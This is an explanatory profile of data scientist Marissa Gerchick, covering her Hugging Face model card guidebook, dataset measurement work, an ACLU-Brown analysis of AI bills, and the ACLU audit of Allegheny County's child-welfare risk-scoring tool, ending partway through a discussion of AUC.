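# Marissa Gerchick: Model Documentation at Hugging Face and Algorithm Audits at the ACLU

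## Career from Stanford to the ACLU

Marissa Gerchick, who also publishes as Marissa Kumar Gerchick, is a data scientist who studies how automated systems affect civil rights. She manages data science work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where she is also the Algorithmic Justice Specialist, and she has an affiliation with Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. The ACLU says she supports its litigation, advocacy and public education on artificial intelligence (AI). Her main publications, all co-written, begin with a 2022 guidebook to model cards, which are documents that developers publish with a machine-learning model to state its intended uses, training data, test results and limits. The others are two 2023 papers on the scores that government agencies use to rank people by risk, and a 2025 study of New York City's audits of hiring tools.

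Most of this work involves algorithm audits, which examine an automated system's design, data or results to find errors or unequal effects. The method depends largely on the auditor's access to the system. The American organisation Consumer Reports (2022) sorts audits into four types. In a code audit, the auditor reads the program itself. The other three can be done from outside: a crowdsourced audit gathers results from volunteers who use the system, a scraping audit collects its output with a script, and a sock puppet audit sends in invented users and compares how the system treats them. Sock puppet audits follow an older method from social science. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, social scientists have run audit studies since the activist research of the 1940s and 1950s, and the classic design sends two people who match in everything but race to the same landlord or employer.

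A civil liberties organisation needs data scientists because many discrimination claims are about rates. Someone who alleges that a screening test turns away Black applicants more often than white ones has to compare the rejection rates and show that the gap is more than chance. The ACLU explains in a job advertisement, *Data Scientist II, Natural Language Processing (NLP) Specialist*, that its Analytics division exists partly to bring "quantitative insights on our issues to the courtroom and the public". Brooke Madubuonwu, the ACLU's director of legal analytics and one of Gerchick's co-authors, leads a team of political scientists, researchers and data scientists that has supported dozens of civil rights lawsuits, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brooke Madubuonwu*.

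In November 2023, Gerchick and Olga Akselrod, a lawyer in the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, wrote for the ACLU about what a good audit requires. They said it should measure a system's failures as well as its successes, report results for separate groups and for their intersections (such as older disabled women), and use data that reflect how people really use the system. The auditors should be independent of whoever built or deployed it. Gerchick and Akselrod warned that a company can game a badly designed audit, or use it to make a discriminatory tool look respectable. They also argued that audits can't fix every problem, and that employers should avoid some high-risk products altogether, such as personality tests and AI-analysed interviews.

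### Stanford, industry and the Senate

Gerchick earned a bachelor's in Mathematical and Computational Science and a master's in Management Science and Engineering from Stanford University. According to the Berkman Klein Center, her master's focused on computational social science, which uses large datasets and statistical models to study society.

In two of her early jobs, Gerchick worked on explainability, meaning methods that show which inputs led a model to a given output. TechCongress' *Marissa Gerchick*, a profile from the start of her time in Washington, places her on the technology team at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that finds technology for US intelligence agencies, and on the data science team at Fiddler Labs, a startup in the San Francisco Bay Area. She was also a data scientist at the Stanford Computational Policy Lab, where she used statistics to measure the effects of policy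 decisions and algorithms in policing and the criminal legal system. The profile doesn't date these jobs, so their exact order is uncertain. Her later work stayed closest to the lab's subject, and both of her 2023 papers are about government risk scores.

In 2021 she became a fellow of TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in congressional offices. She joined the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee under Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and worked on AI, data privacy and connectivity. Tech Policy Press' *Marissa Gerchick* describes her focus more narrowly, as federal legislation and oversight to promote algorithmic accountability.

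The programme published a short essay by each new fellow. In *Meet the Scholars 2021*, Gerchick (2021) described collecting a table and chair from a stranger who was wearing a green sweater with a cartoon dinosaur on it. The next day, her phone showed her an advertisement for the same sweater, from a brand she had never heard of. She guessed that advertisers had combined both people's location data with their purchase histories and demographic details, but a person shown a targeted advertisement has no practical way to check why it appeared.

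Gerchick then turned from the trivial case to serious ones, writing that related systems increasingly govern access to health care, housing, jobs and financial services. She wrote that their flaws do the most harm to Black communities and other marginalised groups, who are often also excluded from technology's benefits. She said she wanted to use the fellowship to listen to communities affected by algorithmic discrimination and weak privacy law, learn from experts in the field, and contribute to stronger protections.

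### Term tabs and Hugging Face

After the Senate, Gerchick went to Harvard, where she was a 2022 Assembly Fellow at the Berkman Klein Center's Institute for Rebooting Social Media. The center had opened this temporary "pop-up" institute in autumn 2021, and its *Reboot Rebuild Reimagine* (2026) recounts the institute's history. Gerchick built *term tabs* there, a tool for looking up how American law defines technical terms. It searches social media bills introduced in Congress and federal technology laws already in force.

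The tool is narrow, but it addresses a real problem for people who draft laws. A bill that regulates "platforms" applies only to companies that fit its definition, and two bills can define the word to cover different companies. With *term tabs*, a congressional aide could compare the definitions without opening each bill.

Gerchick also worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets for download. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she worked on improving model documentation with model cards. The center does not say when she worked there or what her job title was, and the ACLU's biography of her does not mention the company.

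The date of her move to the ACLU therefore has to be inferred. The earliest ACLU article under her name appeared on 6 December 2022, two weeks before Hugging Face published the model card guidebook on 20 December. In the article she writes in the organisation's own voice ("We are calling on the commission"), which a guest contributor would be unlikely to do. Her byline also gives her title as "Data Scientist and Algorithmic Justice Specialist", but this is weaker evidence because websites often update old bylines. She had very probably joined by early December 2022, so the guidebook came out either after she had changed jobs or while the two posts overlapped.

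### At the ACLU

That first article concerned the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which had asked for public comments on commercial surveillance. In *The Federal Government Should Not Waste the Opportunity to Address Algorithmic Discrimination*, Gerchick (2022) urged the agency to adopt binding rules requiring companies to submit their decision-making systems to independent outside auditors, both before building them and continuously after deployment. The auditors would have access to internal company systems under privacy controls. If an evaluation found a risk of bias, the company could and should withdraw the tool. She argued that companies' voluntary efforts had not been enough and would not be. Model cards are mostly voluntary, so the article marks a shift in her requests from better documentation to legal duties.

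Gerchick's collaborators at the ACLU include researchers, lawyers and legal staff. She co-wrote the audit of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which assesses risk in child-neglect reports in Pennsylvania, with Noam Shemtov, Kath Xu and others. Shemtov was then a paralegal in the ACLU's speech, privacy and technology project, and Xu was a fellow in its Women's Rights Project. Akselrod has been Gerchick's most frequent co-author on hiring.

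An older ACLU biography lists Gerchick as a data scientist on the Analytics Team. She still had that title in October 2024, when she and Akselrod wrote about automated hiring in *The Critical Role of Research in the Fight for Algorithmic Accountability* (Gerchick and Akselrod, 2024). By 16 January 2026 she was a manager, the title the ACLU (2026) used when it published her answer to a reader's question about the harms of unregulated AI. She answered that the risk depends on where an institution uses a system, since some uses are fairly benign while others can cause a person to lose a job, a home or their liberty. She said the people and companies that develop and deploy biased systems are responsible for them.

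The job advertisement gives some idea of what the manager's team does. The specialist would report to Gerchick's post and assess proposals from across the ACLU to use AI, including whether AI suits the task at all. The specialist would also build tests of language models for civil rights groups, estimate the environmental impact of the systems in use, and analyse regulatory text for lawsuits. One colleague would be a "Product Manager for Discovery". Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side must hand over documents to the other, often in large numbers, so the product manager probably works on software that helps lawyers search them. On 27 March 2026, Gerchick gave a talk at the Harvard Kennedy School on how she and her team build technology for civil rights litigators.

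The school's notice for that talk also credits her work with supporting legal efforts that "restored millions in terminated health equity research funding", but does not name a lawsuit. The ACLU case that fits best is *APHA v. NIH*, in which the American Public Health Association, a trade union, a reproductive health research organisation and individual scientists sued the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, on 2 April 2025. The NIH had cancelled hundreds of grants in early 2025, at first for links to "gender identity" or to diversity, equity and inclusion, and later for covering subjects such as vaccine hesitancy. According to the ACLU's *APHA v. NIH*, the plaintiffs argued that the agency had acted arbitrarily, ignored instructions from Congress to fund research on health disparities, and used criteria too vague to satisfy the Constitution's guarantee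 of due process.

The federal district court in Massachusetts ruled that summer that the directives behind the cancellations were unlawful. On 21 August 2025 the Supreme Court suspended some of the district court's relief during the appeal. The NIH later agreed to finish reviewing applications it had stalled. The case went to the federal appeals court in Boston, where the ACLU of Massachusetts argued for upholding the original ruling.

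Gerchick's role in the case is unclear. The plaintiffs filed dozens of exhibits, including sworn declarations from scientists and from the organisations that sued, but the ACLU's list of exhibits includes no declaration by her. If this is the case Harvard meant, she most likely did analysis for the lawyers and did not testify.

### The ACLU and Brown report on AI bills

In January 2026 Gerchick returned to the subject of *term tabs*, on a much larger scale, in a report by the ACLU and the Center for Tech Responsibility at Brown University. She is the third of five listed authors. The others are Tuan Pham, who was at Brown and has since moved to Virginia Tech; Evani Radiya-Dixit, an algorithmic justice fellow at the ACLU; Madubuonwu; and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who directs the Brown centre. In the report, the ACLU's technology team thanks the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation,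 which gave the ACLU Foundation $500,000 in 2025 for AI policy analysis and online discrimination testing.

In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Of these, 240 came from Congress and the rest from the states and Washington, D.C. The researchers found the bills by keyword, then sorted them with a topic model, a statistical method that looks for groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each bill as a mixture of those groups. The model produced 12 topics, which the researchers merged by hand into seven clusters. The largest were synthetic content and generative AI, with 542 bills, and AI task forces, with 531. A bill could belong to more than one cluster.

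These counts are better evidence of where AI comes up in legislation than of how many bills attempt to regulate it. The keyword filter accepted any bill that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence", and some of the bills that the researchers list as typical of a topic have little visible connection with AI. Their health examples include a Virginia bill on drug tests for hospital patients, and their education examples include a Texas resolution congratulating a high-school team on winning an agricultural contest.

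In a second analysis, the researchers looked for language copied from model bills, templates that interest groups often write for legislators to adapt. They compared three model bills with the whole collection, sentence by sentence. They counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten of the template's sentences, each ten words or longer, had a match of 80% or more in the bill's text. Twelve bills met this test for a template from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. One was the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress that the ACLU had endorsed and that openly drew on the template.

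Another template reportedly came from Workday, which sells human resources software. The researchers could check their method against reporting by the news outlet *The Record*, which had already identified six state bills that resembled the template. The method missed one of the six, from Connecticut, and found a new one in Oklahoma. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a summary for a general audience, mentions the Oklahoma bill but leaves out the missed Connecticut one. The number of bills similar to Workday's template peaked in 2024 and then declined. The researchers suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the decline. This is plausible, but the data don't test it, and the 2025 figures stop in April.

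The third part deals with definitions inside a single bill and is the closest to *term tabs*. The researchers draw each defined term as a point and add an arrow from one term to another whenever the first term's definition uses the second. If the arrows form a loop, the definitions are circular. In the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on credit and background checks, a "consumer report" must come from a "consumer reporting agency", and an agency counts as one only if it gathers information in order to supply consumer reports. Data brokers have used these circular definitions to argue that some of the law's requirements do not apply to them.

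Pham and colleagues also found a circle in the AI Civil Rights Act, the bill their own side had endorsed. The definition of "process" refers to "personal data", whose definition excludes "de-identified data", whose definition relies on "process". This circle is easy to fix by removing the mention of personal data from the definition of "process". Counting arrows also shows which definitions matter most. In the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, a proposed federal privacy law with 60 defined terms, 36 of the other definitions use the word "individual", while "sensitive covered data" depends on 18 other terms. A legislative aide can use these counts to decide where to look first. Counting can't distinguish a harmless circle from a loophole, and the researchers say that lawyers and civil rights groups still have to read the text.

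Some of the report's recommendations come from difficulties the researchers ran into. States publish bills in different file formats and mark amendments in different ways, so the researchers ask for a common format with tagged definitions and cross-references. They also left out Puerto Rico, whose legislature had introduced more than 20 AI bills in Spanish, because their software could read only English. They ask future researchers to work with native speakers and regional experts, and to use language tools made for the legal texts they study.

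## Model cards and data measurement at Hugging Face

Four years before Gerchick worked on the guidebook, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers release a model card of one or two pages with each trained model. The first author, Margaret Mitchell, was then at Google and later moved to Hugging Face, where Gerchick worked with her on putting the idea into practice.

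In 2018, someone who wanted to use another team's model had no standard way to find out where it failed. Failures often went unnoticed until the model was in use and the people affected complained. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student, whose face was not detected by commercial face recognition systems. She and other researchers then tested such systems and found disproportionate errors for darker-skinned women.

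The original card has nine sections. The first two cover basic details, such as who built the model and when, and the uses the developers intend and those they advise against. The next two cover factors that could change how well the model works, such as the age of the people it is used on, and the metrics the developers chose. The other five cover evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

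The results section should give separate figures for each group of people and for combinations of groups, because looking at one characteristic at a time can mislead. One example is a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that General Motors could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black workers were men in the factory.

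The proposal was voluntary and gave companies a lot of discretion. It allowed for cases where a developer could not describe the training data, and it did not call for revealing proprietary methods.

### The Model Card Guidebook

On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file named README.md, which the site displays as the model's front page. Ezi Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell wrote Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* in 2022 to help people write these cards. They hoped a card could be a "boundary object", meaning a document that people with different backgrounds can all use. The intended readers of a card include developers, students, policymakers and the people a model affects, and the three admit that writing one document for all of them is difficult.

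The guidebook includes Hugging Face's survey of 16 documentation tools, *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools*. Some of the tools describe datasets, including datasheets for datasets and data statements, which both inspired the model card. Method cards are for engineers. Their inventors compare a model card to the nutritional information on a cooked meal, and a method card to the recipe. System cards cover products that combine several models with ordinary software. Meta has published one on how Instagram ranks its feed.

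The team revised the template by looking at the cards of the most downloaded models and noting which sections recurred. They also borrowed from the card for BLOOM, a large open language model. The template separates direct use of a model from downstream use, where someone trains it further or builds it into a larger product. It also has a section on environmental impact, which covers the hardware, running time and region needed to estimate carbon emissions.

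An annotated version explains each field and who should fill it in. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work among three roles:

- The **developer** writes the code and runs the training, so this person supplies the training procedure, technical specifications and test results, and helps with the model's limitations.
- The **sociotechnic** studies how technology and society affect each other, and could be a lawyer, ethicist, sociologist or rights advocate. This person writes about bias and risks, and helps to list the uses that are out of scope.
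- The **project organizer** knows the project as a whole, fills in the basic details and intended uses, and answers questions about the card.

One person can hold more than one role. The team built Hugging Face's *Model_Cards_Writing_Tool*, a web form for people who don't program. Several people can use it to write a card together.

The fifth part is a small user study. According to Hugging Face's *User Studies*, the eight respondents were two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer, a developer advocate, an executive assistant, a monetization lead, a research intern and someone who combined policy management with AI research. The team asked them how they would define a model card, what they liked and disliked about cards, and what they most wanted to know about a model. They also compared three card formats and ranked the sections by the order they would read them in, the order they would write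 them in, and how easy each was to write.

They preferred the plainest format, an existing card for a small language model, and most found a fully interactive version overwhelming. They ranked "Bias, Risks and Limitations" second in both reading and writing order, but found it the hardest to write. When asked what they disliked, one respondent answered "writing them lol bless you", another complained of empty cards, and a third said cards are usually too concise or too verbose. The full answers are in Hugging Face's *Appendix*.

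The team responded by adding suggested text to the form's risk section. They collected existing entries on bias and limitations, picked ones that recurred among heavily downloaded models, and grouped them by model type. A writer who selects a type sees the matching text and can edit it. The team reports that this increased the number of cards people created, but gives no figure.

Eight people are enough to reveal that a form is awkward, but too few to establish what developers in general find hard. Later researchers describe the study as internal to Hugging Face, so the respondents were probably staff. The team didn't select anyone for having been affected by a model, so the study can't show whether people affected by models could use a card.

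### A card for a résumé screener

The annotated template distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A bias is a stereotype, or worse performance for some groups. A risk is a social harm that the model might cause. A limitation is a likely technical failure that a user can do something about. Here is a short card, with invented figures, for an invented model that ranks job applicants' résumés.

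| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Direct use | Ranks English-language résumés for customer-service jobs. A recruiter reads them all and uses the ranking only to decide which to read first. |
| Out-of-scope use | Rejecting applicants automatically, or ranking them for other kinds of job. |
| Training data | 40,000 résumés that one US retailer received from 2015 to 2021, with a label for whether a recruiter offered an interview. |
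| Evaluation | 5,000 résumés from 2022, which two recruiters checked by hand. The model put 10% of qualified applicants in the bottom half: 9% of those without a long career gap, and 24% of those with a gap of more than a year. No results by race or disability, because the résumés do not record them. |
| Bias | The model underrates qualified applicants with long career gaps. |
| Risk | An employer who reads only the top half will miss many carers and people who have been ill. |
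| Limitation | The model scrambles two-column layouts and often loses the work history. |
| Recommendations | Convert two-column résumés to plain text. Read every résumé with a long gap, whatever its rank. |

An uninformative entry on the same model might read: "This model may reflect biases in its training data. Use with caution." This warning is true of nearly every model, and it leaves out which applicants the model underrates, how often, how the developers found out, what they did not test, and what a recruiter should do differently. The longer entry also gives a rejected applicant with a career gap something specific to raise with the employer. Helping people seek a remedy was one of the uses Mitchell and colleagues had in mind in 2018.

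### Measuring a dataset

Many of a model's failures start in its training data, and training sets had become so large that some researchers called them "too large to document". Gerchick is the fourth of ten authors on a paper that proposes calculating facts about a dataset instead of relying only on descriptions. According to a footnote, she did the work as an intern at Hugging Face.

*Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) defines a data measurement as a number that expresses how much of some property the data have. The number must come from the contents of the dataset and can use units such as words, sentences or pixels. The paper collects existing measurements from several fields and sorts them into five families: distance, density, diversity, tendency (such as averages) and association.

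A simple measure of diversity is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the other cat" has four distinct words out of six, so it scores 0.67. If a large batch of text scores lower than other batches of the same size, it may be repetitive. Counting exact duplicates is even simpler. Earlier research had found that duplicates harm language models, but in 2022 counting and removing them was not yet standard.

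Pointwise mutual information measures association. It compares how often two terms occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Suppose 10% of the captions in an image dataset contain "woman" and 5% contain "smile". If the words were unrelated, about 0.5% of captions would contain both. If 2% do, that is four times the expected rate, and the PMI is 2. A PMI of zero would mean no association. The paper uses this pair of words as an example of a stereotype that the measure can reveal and that a model trained on the captions could learn.

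Numbers have two advantages over prose. A computer can recalculate them as each new batch of data arrives, so a developer can change course before training begins, and they allow comparison between datasets. But they can't replace a description. Calculations on the résumés in the example above could show that only a small share contain a long career gap, which a prose summary could easily omit. They wouldn't show that all the résumés came from one retailer, or that the label records recruiters' past choices rather than applicants' ability. The authors recommend publishing measurements inside datasheets and data statements, next to information about sources.

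They also warn that some measurements depend on more than the dataset. Perplexity, for instance, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so two datasets' scores are comparable only if they come from the same model, and that model's biases affect the scores. A number can also look more objective than it is. They compare this to school tests, which measure performance on a task but which people often treat as a measure of a child's ability to learn.

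### What developers disclose

The template is still in use. In June 2026, Hugging Face's general documentation, *Model Cards*, linked to both the template and the annotated version. In September 2026, the annotated version still included a request to cite Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell. The web form was running in September 2025, though most of its files dated from 2022.

The earliest large study is *What's documented in AI?* (2024), by Liang, Rajani and colleagues, including Ozoani. It examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, just before the guidebook appeared. Only 43% of the models (32,111) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify each card's sections and found that 74.3% of cards had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact.

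Cards have since become more common. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected data on every public model created up to 2 September 2026 and found that 2,012,244 of 3,030,698 (66.4%) had a card file. They checked only whether the file existed, and some training software creates one automatically, with placeholders such as "More information needed" in place of content.

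Two studies of data from mid-2024 distinguished real content from placeholder text. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) searched 461,181 model cards and found risk-related sections in 64,116 of them, or 14%. About 85% of those sections had no substance, including 52,983 that kept the template's default text. The other 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described actual risks. Almost all of the risk sections (96%) exactly duplicated another.

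Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues reached a similar figure with a different method in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025). They examined 456,545 ready-to-use models, with or without a card, and removed placeholder text before counting. Developers reported some evaluation for 15.9% of the models and risks or limitations for 2.2%.

More recently, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automated tool to examine 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found documented technical limitations for 16.7% of them, a safety-risk assessment for 9.8% and the datasets for 39.4%. These figures are probably too low, because the tool found no statement of intended use for any model, even though the standard template has a section on uses. The differences between models are more informative. The tool found limitations for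 49% of models whose pages named both a research paper and a dataset, but for only 7% of models with neither.

Model cards are more common among the most popular models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. But many safety sections were general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", and didn't explain how the model had been tested. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes the same pattern in 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Many also mentioned safety, bias and limitations, but few discussed them in depth.

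Even the substantive entries miss some common harms. Rao and colleagues compared the risks described in model cards with real incidents from a public database. Developers wrote mostly about bias, safety and technical failure, which account for over half of the recorded harms. They wrote much less about malicious use and misinformation, the largest group of incidents, probably because these depend on what other people do with a model.

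None of these studies isolates the effect of the guidebook. The number of models grew about fortyfold between the 2022 and 2026 counts, and new users may document less than earlier ones. Still, if a good template were enough to get developers to disclose risks, the share in mid-2024 should have been well above 2%.

### Selective disclosure

Developers write their own cards, so they can leave out whatever makes a model look bad. One respondent in the guidebook's study also warned that, unless other people contribute evaluations, a card may contain biases that the developer is unaware of. To address this, the guidebook recommends that people in several roles share the writing. The team behind it also drafted cards for several dozen models and used Hugging Face's public discussions and change requests to collect feedback and check facts.

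This helps the many developers who lack time or expertise. Chakraborti and colleagues found that individuals had contributed 87.6% of the usable models, so in most cases one person would have to fill all three of the template's roles. In their sample of 7,092 openly documented models, larger teams were more likely to disclose risks, and developers who reported an evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of disclosing risks compared with those who didn't.

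It is less effective with developers who would rather not disclose risks. Among 789 models on a public leaderboard, a one standard deviation increase in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds that a model's card mentioned risks. The estimate is rough because only about 69 of these models had any risk documentation, but it is consistent with the worry that competition rewards performance rather than candour.

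Users don't clearly reward candour either. In late 2022, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by about 2% for the first batch of 26 models, the same as in the comparison group, and by 29% for the second batch of 16. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Chae and colleagues found that a model's downloads had no meaningful relationship to the depth of its documentation, and that who had developed the model mattered more.

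Law could supply the missing incentive, but so far it affects few of these cards. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those who don't. Developers of free open-source models need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found mentions of the Act in only a tiny fraction of cards on Hugging Face, and most of those discussed who was responsible for complying, not how anyone had complied.

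The guidebook sets no penalty for leaving a section blank, and its authors had no power to impose one. Gerchick was by then calling for mandatory outside audits. In 2025, she and her co-authors proposed attaching model cards to hiring audits.

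## Auditing government risk scores

In June 2023, Gerchick published two papers, each with a different group of co-authors, on risk assessment tools, which are statistical models that score people by the estimated chance of an event, such as rearrest or a child's removal from home. Both papers argue that many technical choices in these tools are policy choices. For example, someone has to decide which records count against a family and how high a score must be before an official acts. Developers often make these decisions while building the model, with little public debate.

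The first paper, the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, is an audit of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Gerchick wrote it with Tobi Jegede, Tarak Shah, Ana Gutierrez, Sophie Beiers, Noam Shemtov, Kath Xu, Anjana Samant and Aaron Horowitz. They worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit. According to HRDAG (2023), the investigation had taken more than a year by that March. The paper begins with a footnote from the AFST developers' 2017 report, in which they call a threshold they used to select variables "rather arbitrary". That threshold could have determined whether a family's mental health diagnoses affected its score.

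### From a probability to a label

When someone reports possible child neglect in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a call screener decides whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation of any report of abuse or severe neglect, so the county's risk-scoring tool plays no part in those cases.

For each child in the report, the AFST uses county records to estimate the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years. It converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20. A score of 20 means the estimate would fall in the top 5% of the cases the developers used to test the model, a score of 19 means the next 5%, and so on. The score is therefore a rank, and fewer than half of the children who score 20 later enter foster care.

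The screener does not see a score for each child. The software takes the highest score in the household and applies these rules:

- **High risk:** the highest score is at least 18, and at least one child is under 16. The county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default.
- **Low risk:** every score is 12 or below, and every child is at least 7. The default is not to investigate.
- **No label:** in all other cases, the screener sees the highest score and decides.

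The auditors give the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The report alleges neglect of the 5-year-old, who has the lowest score, but the household is labelled "high risk" because the eldest scored 18 and there are children under 16. Without the eldest, the highest score would be 10 and the household would have no label, since the 5-year-old is too young for the low-risk rule.

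One reason to look beyond the alleged victim is that county staff have to assess every child in a report, as they did before the tool existed. But the county could have shown the screener all three scores. Taking the highest also changes what a score means. About 15% of children score 18 or more, but if siblings' scores were independent, 39% of three-child families would have at least one child who did. Siblings' scores are surely correlated, so the real figure is lower, but larger families still have more chances to reach 18.

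### What the auditors found

The county gave the auditors records of referrals from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, the weights for several versions of the model, and three months of data from the model's use in early 2021. The first version ran from August 2016 to November 2018, according to the county's *Methodology V2* (2019). The auditors mostly analysed the version in use in July 2021. The county had replaced that version by the time the auditors published, but they believed that several of its design choices remained.

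They applied the household rules to the developers' test data and found that the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. A household counted as Black if the records listed anyone in the report as Black. Family size did not explain the gap, since Black households also scored higher on average than other households of the same size. The referrals in the test data came from before the tool existed, so the percentages do not reflect screeners' actual decisions.

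The auditors then retrained the model without certain kinds of data and measured the effect on the AUC (area under the curve), the developers' main performance measure. For this model, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen child who entered foster care had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Without juvenile probation records, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but among households with such records, the share labelled high risk fell by more than 10%.

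Behavioural health records, which cover mental health and substance use, also made little difference to the AUC, but they could raise a child's score. The auditors found children whose data were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used the county's behavioural health services. Children with this marker scored 0 to 3 points higher, and three points would move a child from 15 to 18, the high-risk threshold. The databases cover public services, so a parent who pays for private treatment probably avoids the marker.

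Some variables record whether a person has *ever* been in a system, such as the county jail, juvenile probation or public benefits. A parent can't remove these "ever-in" markers by living differently, and the jail marker applies even if the charge never led to a conviction. The jail marker affected 65% of Black households in the data and 40% of others. Removing all the ever-in variables lowered the AUC to 0.737.

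Most of the racial gap would have remained without these variables, however. For reports that included at least five people, the rules recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the ever-in variables, the gap was 15.6 points.

### The county's case for the tool

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) argues that decisions were worse before the tool. Screeners could not efficiently review all the available records, and different screeners made inconsistent decisions. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means the tool's own score, so the comparison partly assumes that the tool is accurate. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the department agreed with outside ethicists that failing to use a more accurate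 tool would also raise ethical problems.

The county defends using disability-related data by saying they help predict whether a child will be removed from home, though Fortune (2023) reported that some updates to the tool had left such data out. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who developed the tool with Rhema Vaithianathan, told the ABA Journal (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*) that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, computerised or manual, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use.

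A weakness of this defence is that removal is a decision by officials, not a direct measure of harm. If officials have been too quick to take children from disabled parents, disability will predict removal even if the children were in no greater danger. Traci LaLiberte, an expert on disability and child welfare, told Ho and Burke in an interview for the Associated Press investigation *Not magic* that there was no evidence that disabled people harm their children at higher rates.

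The county's evidence on race is stronger. A 2023 study by Katherine Rittenhouse and the tool's two main developers found that, among the highest-risk reports, the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. A Stanford team commissioned by the county also found smaller gaps in investigations, case openings and removals. According to the county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, only the change in case openings was statistically significant, and the study could not separate the tool's effect from that of policies introduced with it. In a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, a similar tool halved the racial gap in investigations.

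These results are compatible with the audit. The Stanford study adjusted for children's scores, and the Rittenhouse figure compares children who all scored high, whereas the audit looked at who gets a high score. A county could treat all families with a score of 18 alike and still investigate Black families more often, because a larger share of them score 18.

The county also stresses that people make the final decision and that investigators never see the score. In an early study, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations. But this discretion does not show that the tool is fair. The auditors cite research in which racial disparities were smaller than they would have been if screeners had always followed the tool. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, reports that caseworkers ignored middling scores,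 paid attention to extreme ones, and seldom changed their decisions to match. If Allegheny's screeners behave similarly, the county's choice of "high risk" threshold matters more than small differences in the middle of the scale.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023. According to the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, neither the county nor the tool's designers responded to the paper. In March 2023, a county spokesman declined to answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about such criticism. The county's 2024 review of research on the tool does not cite the audit.

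In October 2026, the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use. The page says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm" within two years, although the 2024 review says the model predicts court-ordered removal. The US Justice Department began investigating possible disability discrimination in February 2023, according to a lawyer for one of the families who complained. The department declined to comment, and the outcome is unclear.

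### What AUC leaves out

The audit used AUC because the tool's developers had relied on it. In *The Misuse of AUC* (2023), Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick, Malika Mohan, Horowitz and Venkatasubramanian argue that government agencies rely too much on AUC.

AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, but an agency usually has to sort them into groups, such as families to investigate and families to leave alone. Accuracy, the share of people the tool classifies correctly, depends on where the agency sets the threshold. The paper shows that comparing classifiers by AUC and by accuracy can give different results. In this example, two classifiers rank the same ten people from the lowest score to the highest. A plus marks someone who had the outcome, and a minus marks someone who did not.

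| Classifier | Lowest to highest score | AUC | Accuracy at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | − − − + − + − + + + | 0.88 | 80% |
| D | − − − − + + + + − + | 0.84 | 90% |

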